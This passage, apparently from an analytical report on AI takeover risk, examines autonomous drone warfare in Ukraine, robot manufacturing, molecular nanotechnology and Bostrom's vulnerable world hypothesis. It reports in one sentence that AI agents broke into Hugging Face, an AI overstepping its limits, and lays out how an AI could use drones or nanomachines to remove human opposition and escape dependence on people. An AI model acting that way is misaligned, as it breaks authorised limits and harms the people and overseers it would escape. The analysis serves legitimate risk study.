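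Larger drones use similar guidance at longer distances. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes strike drones that have a range of 30–200 kilometres, cost thousands of dollars each and resist jamming. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

Choosing a target is a bigger step than flying to one, and there is less evidence that drones do it. In early 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, reviews later cases in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026):

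- Ukrainian analysts took apart Russian V2U drones and found a small computer able to run software that selects and attacks targets. Versions from late 2025 had no equipment for an operator to communicate with them.
- In July 2026 Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target area, and software on the drone picked the exact point to hit. The strike killed three civilians.
- Fedorov said that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link. Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

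An earlier claim has weaker support. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in a test in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The government hasn't confirmed this. McAuliffe notes that other reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have chosen their targets.

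Coordinated groups are less advanced still. Russia has networked drones so that each one relays the radio signal to its neighbours, which makes them harder to jam, according to The Strategist. But relaying a signal is much simpler than planning an attack together. McAuliffe describes the next step as swarms of up to thousands of drones that change their behaviour as they communicate. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that Britain has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI swarms.

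The evidence so far suggests that self-guiding drones are in regular use and that a few drones pick their own targets. McAuliffe thinks drones with any autonomous functions are only a small share of the millions both armies have used. Policing a city would also be much harder than recognising a tank, because a drone would have to tell a rebel from someone walking home.

### What language models add

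Most of this software isn't a language model. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that its AI is very different from the kind that powers Claude. It runs on a small computer inside the drone and has learned from hours of combat footage to recognise objects such as vehicles. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that such a system compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the drone's flight accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

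A language model is usually too large and slow to steer a small drone, but it could write and test guidance software, help engineers design parts, or plan an operation. It might also command many drones at once. For example, if ordered to keep vehicles off a bridge, it could divide the work between drones, read their reports and send replacements.

Armies already use software for parts of this job. Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as weapons. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) says this software assigns targets across hundreds of vehicles and weapons. Neither source describes the software as a language model. *The Dangers of LLMs* speculates that one person might eventually use language models as "officers"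 in charge of a swarm.

If a swarm took its commands from a data centre, an enemy could jam them, which is the weakness that terminal guidance removes. A language model would therefore be most useful before the drones launch, or in places where nobody is jamming. A government that uses drones against its own unarmed citizens would face little risk of jamming.

### The cost of attack and of defence

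MacAskill and Moorhouse write that building and operating a drone swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. That depends on what the defender uses. A Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, costs around $35,000 by common estimates. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at each Shahed spends over 100 times as much as the attacker.

Ukraine has found a cheaper defence, which is to ram the Shahed with an interceptor drone that costs roughly $2,500. Even if it took three to stop one Shahed, the defender would spend $7,500, about a fifth of what the attacker spent. Just Security reports that by early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and that interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region in February.

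Russia's defences also stop most Ukrainian strike drones. About 10% reach their targets, according to a study by the British defence institute RUSI, described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia has too many sites to defend them all, so Ukraine looks for the unprotected ones.

Smaller drones shift the balance back towards the attacker. A $2,500 interceptor costs about seven times as much as an FPV drone, and nobody could intercept billions of insect-sized drones one at a time. But drones that small have little force, and a closed window or steel mesh might stop many of them. Nobody has fought such a swarm, so claims that the attacker would win are mostly extrapolated from larger drones.

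### Robots as weapons and as workers

Robots matter twice in a takeoff, because armed ones could defeat human opposition and working ones could make an AI self-sufficient.

The Decoder reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, and describes the capture of a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Such robots reduce the danger to soldiers but still depend on them. The Decoder warns that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", and in a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

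Physical work such as repair is harder to automate than attack because it tolerates fewer failures. A military may still buy strike drones if only one in ten reaches its target, but a robot that repairs one power line in ten and damages the others is useless. Repair also requires dexterity and the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults. An AI could therefore have a formidable army years before it had a robot workforce that could maintain it.

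The number of robots is another obstacle. Factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms that repeat one task in a fixed place. Suppose an AI needed 50 million capable robots (an invented figure) to run a minimal industrial economy. Building them would take more than 90 years at the 2024 rate, or about seven years if output doubled every year.

If robots built more robots, their numbers could keep doubling for a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and argue that shortages of materials probably wouldn't stop it early. The factories that made robots could also make drones. Whoever controlled the factories would gain both weapons and workers, and would depend less and less on people who might object.

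Karnofsky's suggestion that people might build their own replacements looks plausible here, because companies have commercial reasons to automate their factories and governments want robot armies for protection. Thomas reports that Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots".

### Who could have such an arsenal before AGI

Some of the software already exists without AGI. Terminal guidance requires little more than recognising objects and steering towards them, which strongly supports premise 5, that a dangerous technology can require competence in fewer fields than AGI does. Manufacturing is the main obstacle, so premise 7 fails for any group that doesn't already have factories. A state with factories could probably field enough armed drones to intimidate its own population before AGI arrives, but it would need human supervisors until the drones became better at telling people apart.

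A swarm with a drone for every person on Earth is much less likely to arrive before AGI. It would need new components and highly automated factories, and an AI that could design both and run the factories might already be close to AGI. Today, neither arsenal fits this report's definition of a powerful technology, because both take a lot of labour and material.

States are therefore the most likely owners of a large drone force. *The Dangers of LLMs* similarly compares AI weapons to machine guns, which favoured the governments and large organisations that could afford the most of them. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) counts more than 160 companies that make FPV drones, and OSW (2025), a Polish policy institute, puts Ukraine's 2025 budget for domestically made drones at about $18.5 billion. A small group could not hide purchases on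 that scale. It could use a few hundred drones for assassinations or a massacre, but that would kill far fewer than the ten million people in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a future manufacturer might build insect-sized drones "quickly and secretively", and that a large company might pass them off as toys or farm equipment. Highly automated factories would also employ fewer people who could report what they saw. Secret production is a serious possibility after an industrial explosion, but today's drone makers need thousands of workers and long supply chains.

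Outsiders can see drone factories more easily than drone software. Gerald Mako, who reported on the 2024 test for Small Wars Journal, points out that an army can give its existing drones new abilities with a software update. Ukraine's rules require a person to verify the target in the final stage, while Russia's position, as McAuliffe describes it, puts less weight on human verification. Azhnyuk told NPR that a country that refused to let AI make decisions would lose to an enemy that allowed it. If both sides come to agree with him, they could remove the human operator from millions of existing drones through software updates.

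## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology refers to machines that place atoms or molecules exactly where a design specifies and can build copies of themselves. If such machines are possible, their number would not be limited by factory production, as the number of drones is. The first machine might take enormous effort to build, but if every machine made one copy a day, there would be more than a trillion after 40 days.

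These machines often appear in takeover scenarios because they could remove human opposition and make an AI self-sufficient, as in Yudkowsky's 2022 story. If they existed, they would pass the scale and labour tests more easily than any other candidate. But nobody has built one, and it is unclear how much of the work of inventing them an AI could do by thinking alone.

### Drexler's proposal

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that factories could build smaller factories, and so on down to the scale of molecules. Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers" that would position molecules for precisely chosen reactions. According to Baum's summary of the book in *Nanotechnology* (2003), assemblers would build anything without pollution, make people nearly immortal and open up the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-copying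 assemblers could threaten all life on Earth.

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, is much more technical. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. He proposed to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a method called mechanosynthesis. In his proposed factory, the smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices for assembly. He calculated that moving parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery would make a million times as much.

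This factory is very different from a swarm. Drexler wrote in 2003 that it would contain no "roaming, replicating nanobots". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as natural gas or propane. An AI that had one could make more factories, along with weapons, chips and solar panels, but someone would have to connect the first one to power. The machines in Yudkowsky's story run on air and sunlight. They would be much harder to design because they would have to do much of what the factory does without any outside supply.

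### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He made two objections in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, a tool would have to control every atom near it, and the many "fingers" this required would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the tool could not release them.

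Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. In the letters that Baum published, Smalley accepted this and raised a better objection. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or a crystal of silicon, and that a machine that worked without water would need chemistry nobody had discovered. Drexler replied that precise positioning could replace water, since a machine that controls where molecules meet prevents most unwanted reactions. Smalley expected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

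Drexler was right about fingers, since ribosomes are machines that build complicated things molecule by molecule. Smalley also exaggerated the limits of biology. Chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents, and algae called diatoms grow glass shells. But Smalley's point about the short list was good. A nanofactory needs a large set of dry reactions that all work reliably, and Drexler supported them with theory but no experiments.

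Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 the US National Research Council published something close to one in a wider review of federal nanotechnology research. It found that theorists could do the calculations, but nobody could reliably predict which reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiencies such systems would achieve. The council did not dismiss the idea, as Smalley had, but it did not accept that Drexler's calculations had settled the matter. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

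### Three things that share a name

The word "nanotechnology" was confusing from the start. In 1990 Whole Earth Review (1990) found one expert using it for very small electronic devices, another for the chemistry of complex molecules, and Drexler for self-copying robots. For the argument about takeoff, it helps to separate three things:

| Kind of nanotechnology | Examples | Can it copy itself? | Does it exist? |
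|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond-like machines | Drexler's factory and its products | It could, if it worked | No |
| Engineered proteins and cells | Designed enzymes, bacteria with altered genes | Cells can, but proteins can't do so alone | Yes |
| Ordinary nanoscale materials | Nanodiamonds, carbon nanotubes | No | Yes, in commercial products |

Nanodiamonds belong to the third kind, although their name suggests the first. They are tiny crystals, and a book chapter excerpted by Taylor & Francis lists several ways to make them, including one that uses explosions. Confusing the two kinds has had serious consequences. IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotech Terrorists Apparently Don't Know What Nanotechnology Is* describes a group that claimed responsibility for at least two bomb attacks on researchers in Mexico. The group wrote in its manifesto that it feared nanoparticles would reproduce and smother all life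 as "gray goo", but ordinary nanoparticles can't reproduce.

### The attempt to build with diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most detailed account of what happened to Drexler's idea. The physicist tried to find out what Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" referred to, and found no scientific paper that used it. However, in the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration had begun a real research programme on building with diamond-like carbon. Its leaders, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to have machines assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

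One of their papers simulated a very simple step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. At this scale, a tool can hold the atoms only by forming a chemical bond with them, and it must break that bond without breaking their new bond to the surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then tearing it away. In the simulation, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, because the carbon atoms tended to come away with it. A silicon version failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse, and a stray hydrogen atom could ruin a tool.

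A later paper from the group used a more advanced simulation, in which the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found this hard to believe, because the atoms would have to end up in a higher-energy state. A commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's post pointed out that the first simulation may have neglected vibrational energy, which could favour success. The two papers report completely different results for the first step, and only an experiment could show which was right.

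The experiment never got that far. The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had criticized the idea. He told titotal by email that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. The microscope scans the surface with a very sharp tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, but diamond is so hard that they must move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Because the team couldn't see the atoms clearly, it couldn't have told whether a placement had worked. It switched to silicon, where it used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

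titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty wrote that swarms of nanobots "won't be with us anytime soon", and noted that nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Supporters had been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and Drexler's own rough figure had been 2015. A commenter in the discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complains that Drexler's arguments about the future were persuasive but "turned out to be badly wrong".

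This history is good evidence that the work is hard, but fairly weak evidence that it is impossible. One small team tried for less than a year, with one material and little money. A commenter on titotal's post had heard of two or three companies that are still trying.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a machine builds something in N steps and makes a mistake at each step with probability e. If the mistakes are independent and a single one spoils the product, the chance of a flawless product is:

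(1 − e)^N ≈ exp(−eN), when e is small

For a product that takes a million steps, this gives:

| Error rate per step | Chance of a flawless product |
|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 99% |
| One in a million | 37% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| One in 10,000 | Practically zero (about 4 × 10^−44) |

At one atom per step, a million steps would produce a cube of diamond only about 18 nanometres wide, far smaller than a bacterium.

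Nobody has built diamond this way, so there is no measured error rate. People sometimes quote 80% per atom, which matches the early simulation of the germanium tool and doesn't seem to come from a laboratory. At that rate, a machine would place ten atoms correctly in a row about once in ten million attempts. Researchers have done much better at sliding atoms across a flat surface, which is much easier than picking them up and stacking them. In 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by rearranging thousands of chlorine atoms on copper.

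Living cells show how to cope with errors. When a bacterium copies its DNA, the copying enzyme chooses a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000. The enzyme checks its own work and removes most of these mistakes, and other enzymes repair most of the rest, so only about one in a billion letters ends up wrong. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, so the chance of a perfect copy is:

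- without checking or repair: exp(−46) ≈ 10^−20
- with both: exp(−0.0046) ≈ 99.5%

A nanofactory could check its work too. Suppose it makes one error per 10,000 steps, or about 100 errors in a million-step product. If it builds 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps each, about 90% of the blocks will be flawless. It can discard the rest, and if joining two blocks is as reliable as any other step, the final assembly will also succeed about 90% of the time. A self-copying machine can tolerate a lower success rate. At the 37% rate in the table, a machine that makes three copies before it breaks leaves 1.1 working copies on average, which is enough for growth.

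The formula therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's factory. He planned for spare parts to take over from broken ones, and claimed that each step could be as reliable as a digital switch in a computer. But discarding flawed blocks requires detecting a single misplaced atom, and Moriarty's team couldn't see the atoms on diamond clearly enough to do that. Somebody would also have to build the factory's first inspection machinery without any such machinery to check the work, a problem cells don't have because they already contain theirs.

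### Replies to titotal

Many readers thought titotal had asked the wrong question by considering how fast people would develop nanotechnology. One commenter asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. The commenter "wildly" guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only 5% that it would use diamond-like material, because something merely good enough should be much easier to find. titotal gave the diamond version a 0–10% chance of being possible at all, but was over 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist.

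titotal and the commenter largely agreed about what is possible but disagreed about how long experiments would take. titotal argued that an AI relying on human laboratories must work at human speed, and that to do without them it must first have people build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter thought a year or two might be enough if the superintelligences had an obedient nation. titotal replied that somebody in that nation would probably warn the rest of the world, and that an AI able to prevent this would hardly need nanotechnology. This seems right, so nanotechnology can explain how an AI takes over only if the AI can develop it before it has the resources of a country.

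Other replies gave up on diamond-based designs but defended the general idea. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that there are so many possible designs that one with similar effects would probably work. But having so many possible designs can also slow the search for one that works.

Yudkowsky wrote to titotal that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal objected that covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry, so all bacteria are full of them. Yudkowsky seems to mean that strong bonds would replace the weak attractions that hold a folded protein in shape. Stronger bonds are not always better. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* notes that a large diamond crystal withstands impacts less well than some materials made of protein. Weak attractions also let a molecule grip something and release it, which was difficult with the germanium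 tool.

Other readers asked whether there was enough energy. One commenter on titotal's post estimated that sunlight would take thousands of years to turn 1% of the carbon dioxide in the air into diamond machines. Somebody else used the same figures and got about 30 years for all of it. Both estimates are much too high, because they start from 10^20 moles of carbon dioxide, which is roughly the amount of gas in the entire atmosphere. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, or 7.5 × 10^16 moles. Converting it takes about 390 kilojoules per mole, and the Earth receives about 10^17 watts of sunlight:

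- energy needed: 7.5 × 10^16 × 390,000 ≈ 3 × 10^22 joules
- time: 3 × 10^22 ÷ 10^17 = 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days

No swarm could capture all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but a weapon would also need far less carbon. Half a million tonnes of machines would put a microgram in every cubic metre of the lowest kilometre of air. Even if they captured only one part in 100,000 of the sunlight, in about five hours they could collect enough energy to make half a million tonnes of diamond. The energy supply is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the idea, and the chemistry is a much better one.

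### Whether thought can replace experiment

Yudkowsky thinks we know the physics well enough to be confident that such machines are possible. In his takeover story, a superintelligence gets from mail-order proteins to such machines with hardly any trial and error. A commenter on titotal's post suggested that a superintelligence might manage this by noticing patterns in existing data that people have missed, inventing faster methods of simulation, or restricting itself to materials that are easy to predict.

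Another commenter imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and almost no experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing nanotechnology. A critic who was running a company to develop Drexler's ideas rejected this completely. He wrote that if he held up some fingers behind his back, the 10,000 experts could think for a billion years and still not know how many he was holding up.

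The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the laws of quantum mechanics determine how atoms behave, while nothing they know determines the number of fingers. An AI could in principle calculate whether the germanium tool works, but the exact equations are far too hard to solve for more than a few atoms, so scientists use approximations. Ten times as many atoms take roughly 1,000 times as much computing with a common fast method, and about ten million times as much with a more accurate one. The standard fast methods also handle some of the weak attractions between molecules badly, though corrections exist. An AI might invent better approximations, but it would need reliable measurements to know when to trust them.

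Published measurements may not be enough to show which approximation is right, because the papers come from many laboratories, some contain mistakes and a few are fraudulent. Mechanosynthesis research has no dataset comparable to the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on, and very few laboratories are equipped to produce one.

Moriarty's work supports both sides. The simulations did not predict the trouble with microscope tips, which is the kind of practical problem that theorists miss. But in 2004, four years before he began his own experiments on diamond, he used his experience with other materials to predict serious trouble positioning the tools. A superintelligence that had read everything about microscopes might have predicted it too, and started with silicon. Nobody knows whether the experiments it still needed would take months or decades.

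A commenter on titotal's post noted that an AI might need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that much computing power. Large quantum computers might avoid this problem because they could simulate chemistry more efficiently, but an AI would have to wait for those too.

### Proteins as a first step

Drexler expected the path to diamond machines to be indirect. According to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes from a conversation with him, he suggested starting with devices that join biological molecules. These would help build more capable devices and, eventually, dry factories that work with hard materials. AI has helped much more with the first stage than with anything involving diamond.

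David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes, designed from scratch with AI, that carry out a multistep reaction. Their measured structures closely matched the designs, which is evidence that an AI can correctly specify where the parts of a molecule should go. The Evo models similarly designed whole genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria.

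AI has also helped with harder materials, though less precisely. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, proposes crystals with properties that a user specifies. Given a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, it proposed a material that measured 169 when chemists made it. In the same year, Meta released a dataset of more than 100 million quantum-chemistry calculations for training fast models to imitate slow simulations. Neither project places individual atoms, and chemists still make the materials MatterGen proposes by mixing and heating.

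Even the most automated research still requires many experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory in a search for cheaper ways to make proteins outside cells. The search lowered the cost by about 40% after roughly 36,000 test reactions. Robots can run that many because each reaction is small, quick and similar to the others. Building the first working part of a nanofactory would be more like Moriarty's ten months of work with one microscope.

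Drexler's route also has a gap in the middle, because nobody has shown how soft proteins in water could make a dry machine out of hard material. titotal asked why a tool would work better when held by a wobbly protein than by a precise computer-controlled microscope, and how the protein would stop two tools from sticking together. Diatoms show that proteins can help to shape glass, but a glass shell is far simpler than a factory.

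An AI might decide to use only biology. Another commenter on titotal's post thought that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone without any diamond. Such bacteria would be an engineered pathogen and, like the others, would offer no obvious way to manufacture chips.

### Whether it could arrive before AGI

Nanotechnology might satisfy premise 5, that developing the technology requires competence in fewer fields than AGI does. Yudkowsky's safest plan involved an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology. But human experts have made little progress for decades, so an AI would probably have to be much better than they are. Premise 7, that physical work adds no long delay, looks false unless somebody finds a route that needs surprisingly few experiments. Among the technologies in this report, only mirror life seems to have comparable problems with laboratory work, and there scientists at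 least have living cells to copy.

The commenter who imagined the 10,000 engineers thought the dispute was mostly unimportant for a related reason. They expected weaker AI systems to make people obsolete before any AI was clever enough to invent nanotechnology quickly. In a later discussion, someone else expected that an AI would find it easier to persuade people to let it build robot mines and factories than to develop nanotechnology. If they are right, nanotechnology would come after the takeover and only speed up what followed.

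That reply assumes that weaker AI spreads widely first, as Christiano expects. Nanotechnology would matter much more in the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky fears. One reader of titotal's post argued that easy nanotechnology is central to the scenario in which everyone dies without warning. An AI that needs years of experiments or a global supply chain gives people many more chances to notice what it is doing.

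## What follows if the technology comes first

A superhuman AI might use a dangerous technology without anyone's help. If the technology arrives while AI is still weak at most things, the most likely users are people, whether a government, a small group that wants to kill, or a laboratory that doesn't understand what it has made. An AI agent with one strong skill could also do harm by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

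A weapon alone wouldn't let an AI short of AGI start a takeoff. An AI that can break into software but can't run a company could do little with the companies it breaks into. A catastrophe or one state's dominance over the others is more likely, and either could come years before AGI.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but a technology can't be uninvented.

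His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that they share.
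- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, more than 100 times Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

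Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a bomb had then turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them the secret. The American government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the students it expelled would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

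Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000 as electricity. Physicists in 1933 had no way to know that the materials would be so hard to make, so Bostrom has good reason to call the outcome lucky.

### Four types of vulnerability

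Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization:

- **Easy nukes (Type-1).** The technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation.
- **Safe first strike (Type-2a).** A few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so. Nuclear submarines reduced this danger in the Cold War, because neither side could destroy them all in a surprise attack.
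- **Worse global warming (Type-2b).** Very many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type-0).** The technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause devastation by accident. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation happened in 1954, when American scientists expected a bomb test to release 6 megatons and it released 15.

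Bostrom names biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, killer drone swarms and AI as possible cases of a safe first strike. The evidence on each technology suggests a slightly different matching:

| Technology | Closest type | Reason | What has prevented devastation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software | Easy nukes | Many criminals can do it | Each attack does limited, mostly repairable harm |
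| Engineered pathogens | Easy nukes | One release can spread worldwide | Few people have both the skill and the wish |
| Mirror bacteria | Surprising strangelets | Scientists worked towards them before seeing the danger | Nobody can make one, and leading researchers have stopped trying |
| Drone swarms | Safe first strike | States can afford them | Nuclear powers could still retaliate |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Safe first strike, then easy nukes if it spreads | The first owner could build an arsenal very fast | Nobody has built a working machine |
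| Economic dependence on AI | Worse global warming | Each firm gains by replacing its workers | Firms and governments still need people |

Some technologies fit more than one type. For example, a government with a stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered has a reason to attack early, because a flaw becomes useless once somebody fixes it.

A technology can be of the easy-nukes type if it is extremely easy to use and moderately harmful, or moderately easy and extremely harmful. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,200 people worldwide. Suppose that everyone in this group who has the necessary skill attacks and succeeds:

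- If anybody can use the technology, there are 8,200 attackers. They cause devastation if each kills about 150,000 people.
- If one person in 10,000 can use it, there is about one attacker, who would have to kill 1.2 billion.

Language models matter in this calculation because they could increase the number of people with the skill.

Reducing the number of willing attackers helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower the risk by only 5–10%, since nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need. Halving prevents devastation only if that number lies between half the present total and all of it. If the number could be anywhere in a range of four orders of magnitude below the present total, with each order equally likely, the chance is:

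log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 = 0.30 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5%

By the same reasoning, a chatbot that turned away half of its would-be attackers would reduce the risk only slightly.

### Dominance and other risks from narrow AI

Bostrom's definition of devastation doesn't cover a case where a government uses drones to gain permanent control while killing comparatively few people. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but most of his discussion is about destruction.

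In 2021, Richard Ngo put such a government near the top of his list of risks from AI that is narrow and has no goals of its own. He ended by asking what would make global totalitarianism, wars between great powers and the misuse of AI more likely, and what could harm digital minds if they deserve moral concern.

On totalitarianism, he argued that a ruling group needs fewer people as AI does more of the work of controlling the population. In the extreme case, a single dictator could rule forever. This fits the evidence on drones, which look better suited to controlling unarmed citizens than to defeating a nuclear power.

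He divided manipulation into propaganda aimed at the public and "mind-hacking", in which an AI targets one politician. He expected propaganda to affect each person less but to be harder to ban. The later persuasion experiments fit his view that propaganda has weaker effects, since most of the effect faded within months, but they didn't test mind-hacking.

Ngo was less worried that a single fault could disable an electricity grid or other service that AI controls, because he expected ordinary precautions to deal with it. That expectation looks less reliable now that AI agents can search for such faults deliberately, because engineers can plan for a random failure more easily than for an attacker who chooses the worst moment.

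### Recipes for ruin and the Friendly World Hypothesis

The physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, a narrower question than Bostrom's. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) defines such a recipe as a simple, cheap set of instructions that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions.

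Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range rather than exact opposites. He says he implicitly believed the friendly view for most of his life and now doubts it.

The friendly view has some historical support. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines telling somebody in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. Ruin would have seemed certain to that person, but people developed laws, courts and democracy. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a great deal, but doubts that government will always improve fast enough.

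Another argument for the friendly view is that if a terrible reaction were easy to start, it would already have happened by accident in nature. Nielsen replies that natural processes try combinations at random from a vast number, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and have no reason to expect one until they learn enough chemistry to burn the whole surface. He hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a world can stay safe for a long time only because no one knows how to start the reaction.

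A narrow AI system could supply the missing understanding. So far, better knowledge has made software attacks much easier, but laboratory skill, factories and unreliable reactions still limit the other technologies. Such obstacles may keep a world friendly for a long time, until somebody removes one.

Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on the environment in which it is used. Nielsen points out that a pathogen may be harmless to an immune population and deadly to one without immunity. He also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. If any exist, better defences won't help much against them, and people would have to avoid the research that leads to them.

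### Whether the AI's goals matter

Nielsen argues that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it gives, whether a person or the AI uses that power. For example, a perfectly obedient AI could still help a doomsday cult. His argument assumes that superintelligence exists, but he agrees that the vulnerable world hypothesis is really about science and technology. AI matters to it because AI could find in a few years what might have taken people centuries.

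Nielsen doubts that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests will hold for long. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Companies and armies will also disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. He concludes that much alignment work (work to make AI do what people intend) increases the danger by making AI a better product. One of his examples is the training method that made ChatGPT polite enough for the public.

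His argument is strongest for abilities that anybody can download. But while only a few companies have the most capable models, they can restrict access to a dangerous skill through refusals and checks on customers, much as guards restrict access to plutonium. For hacking, these restrictions may work only for the few months before open models catch up, but even that gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

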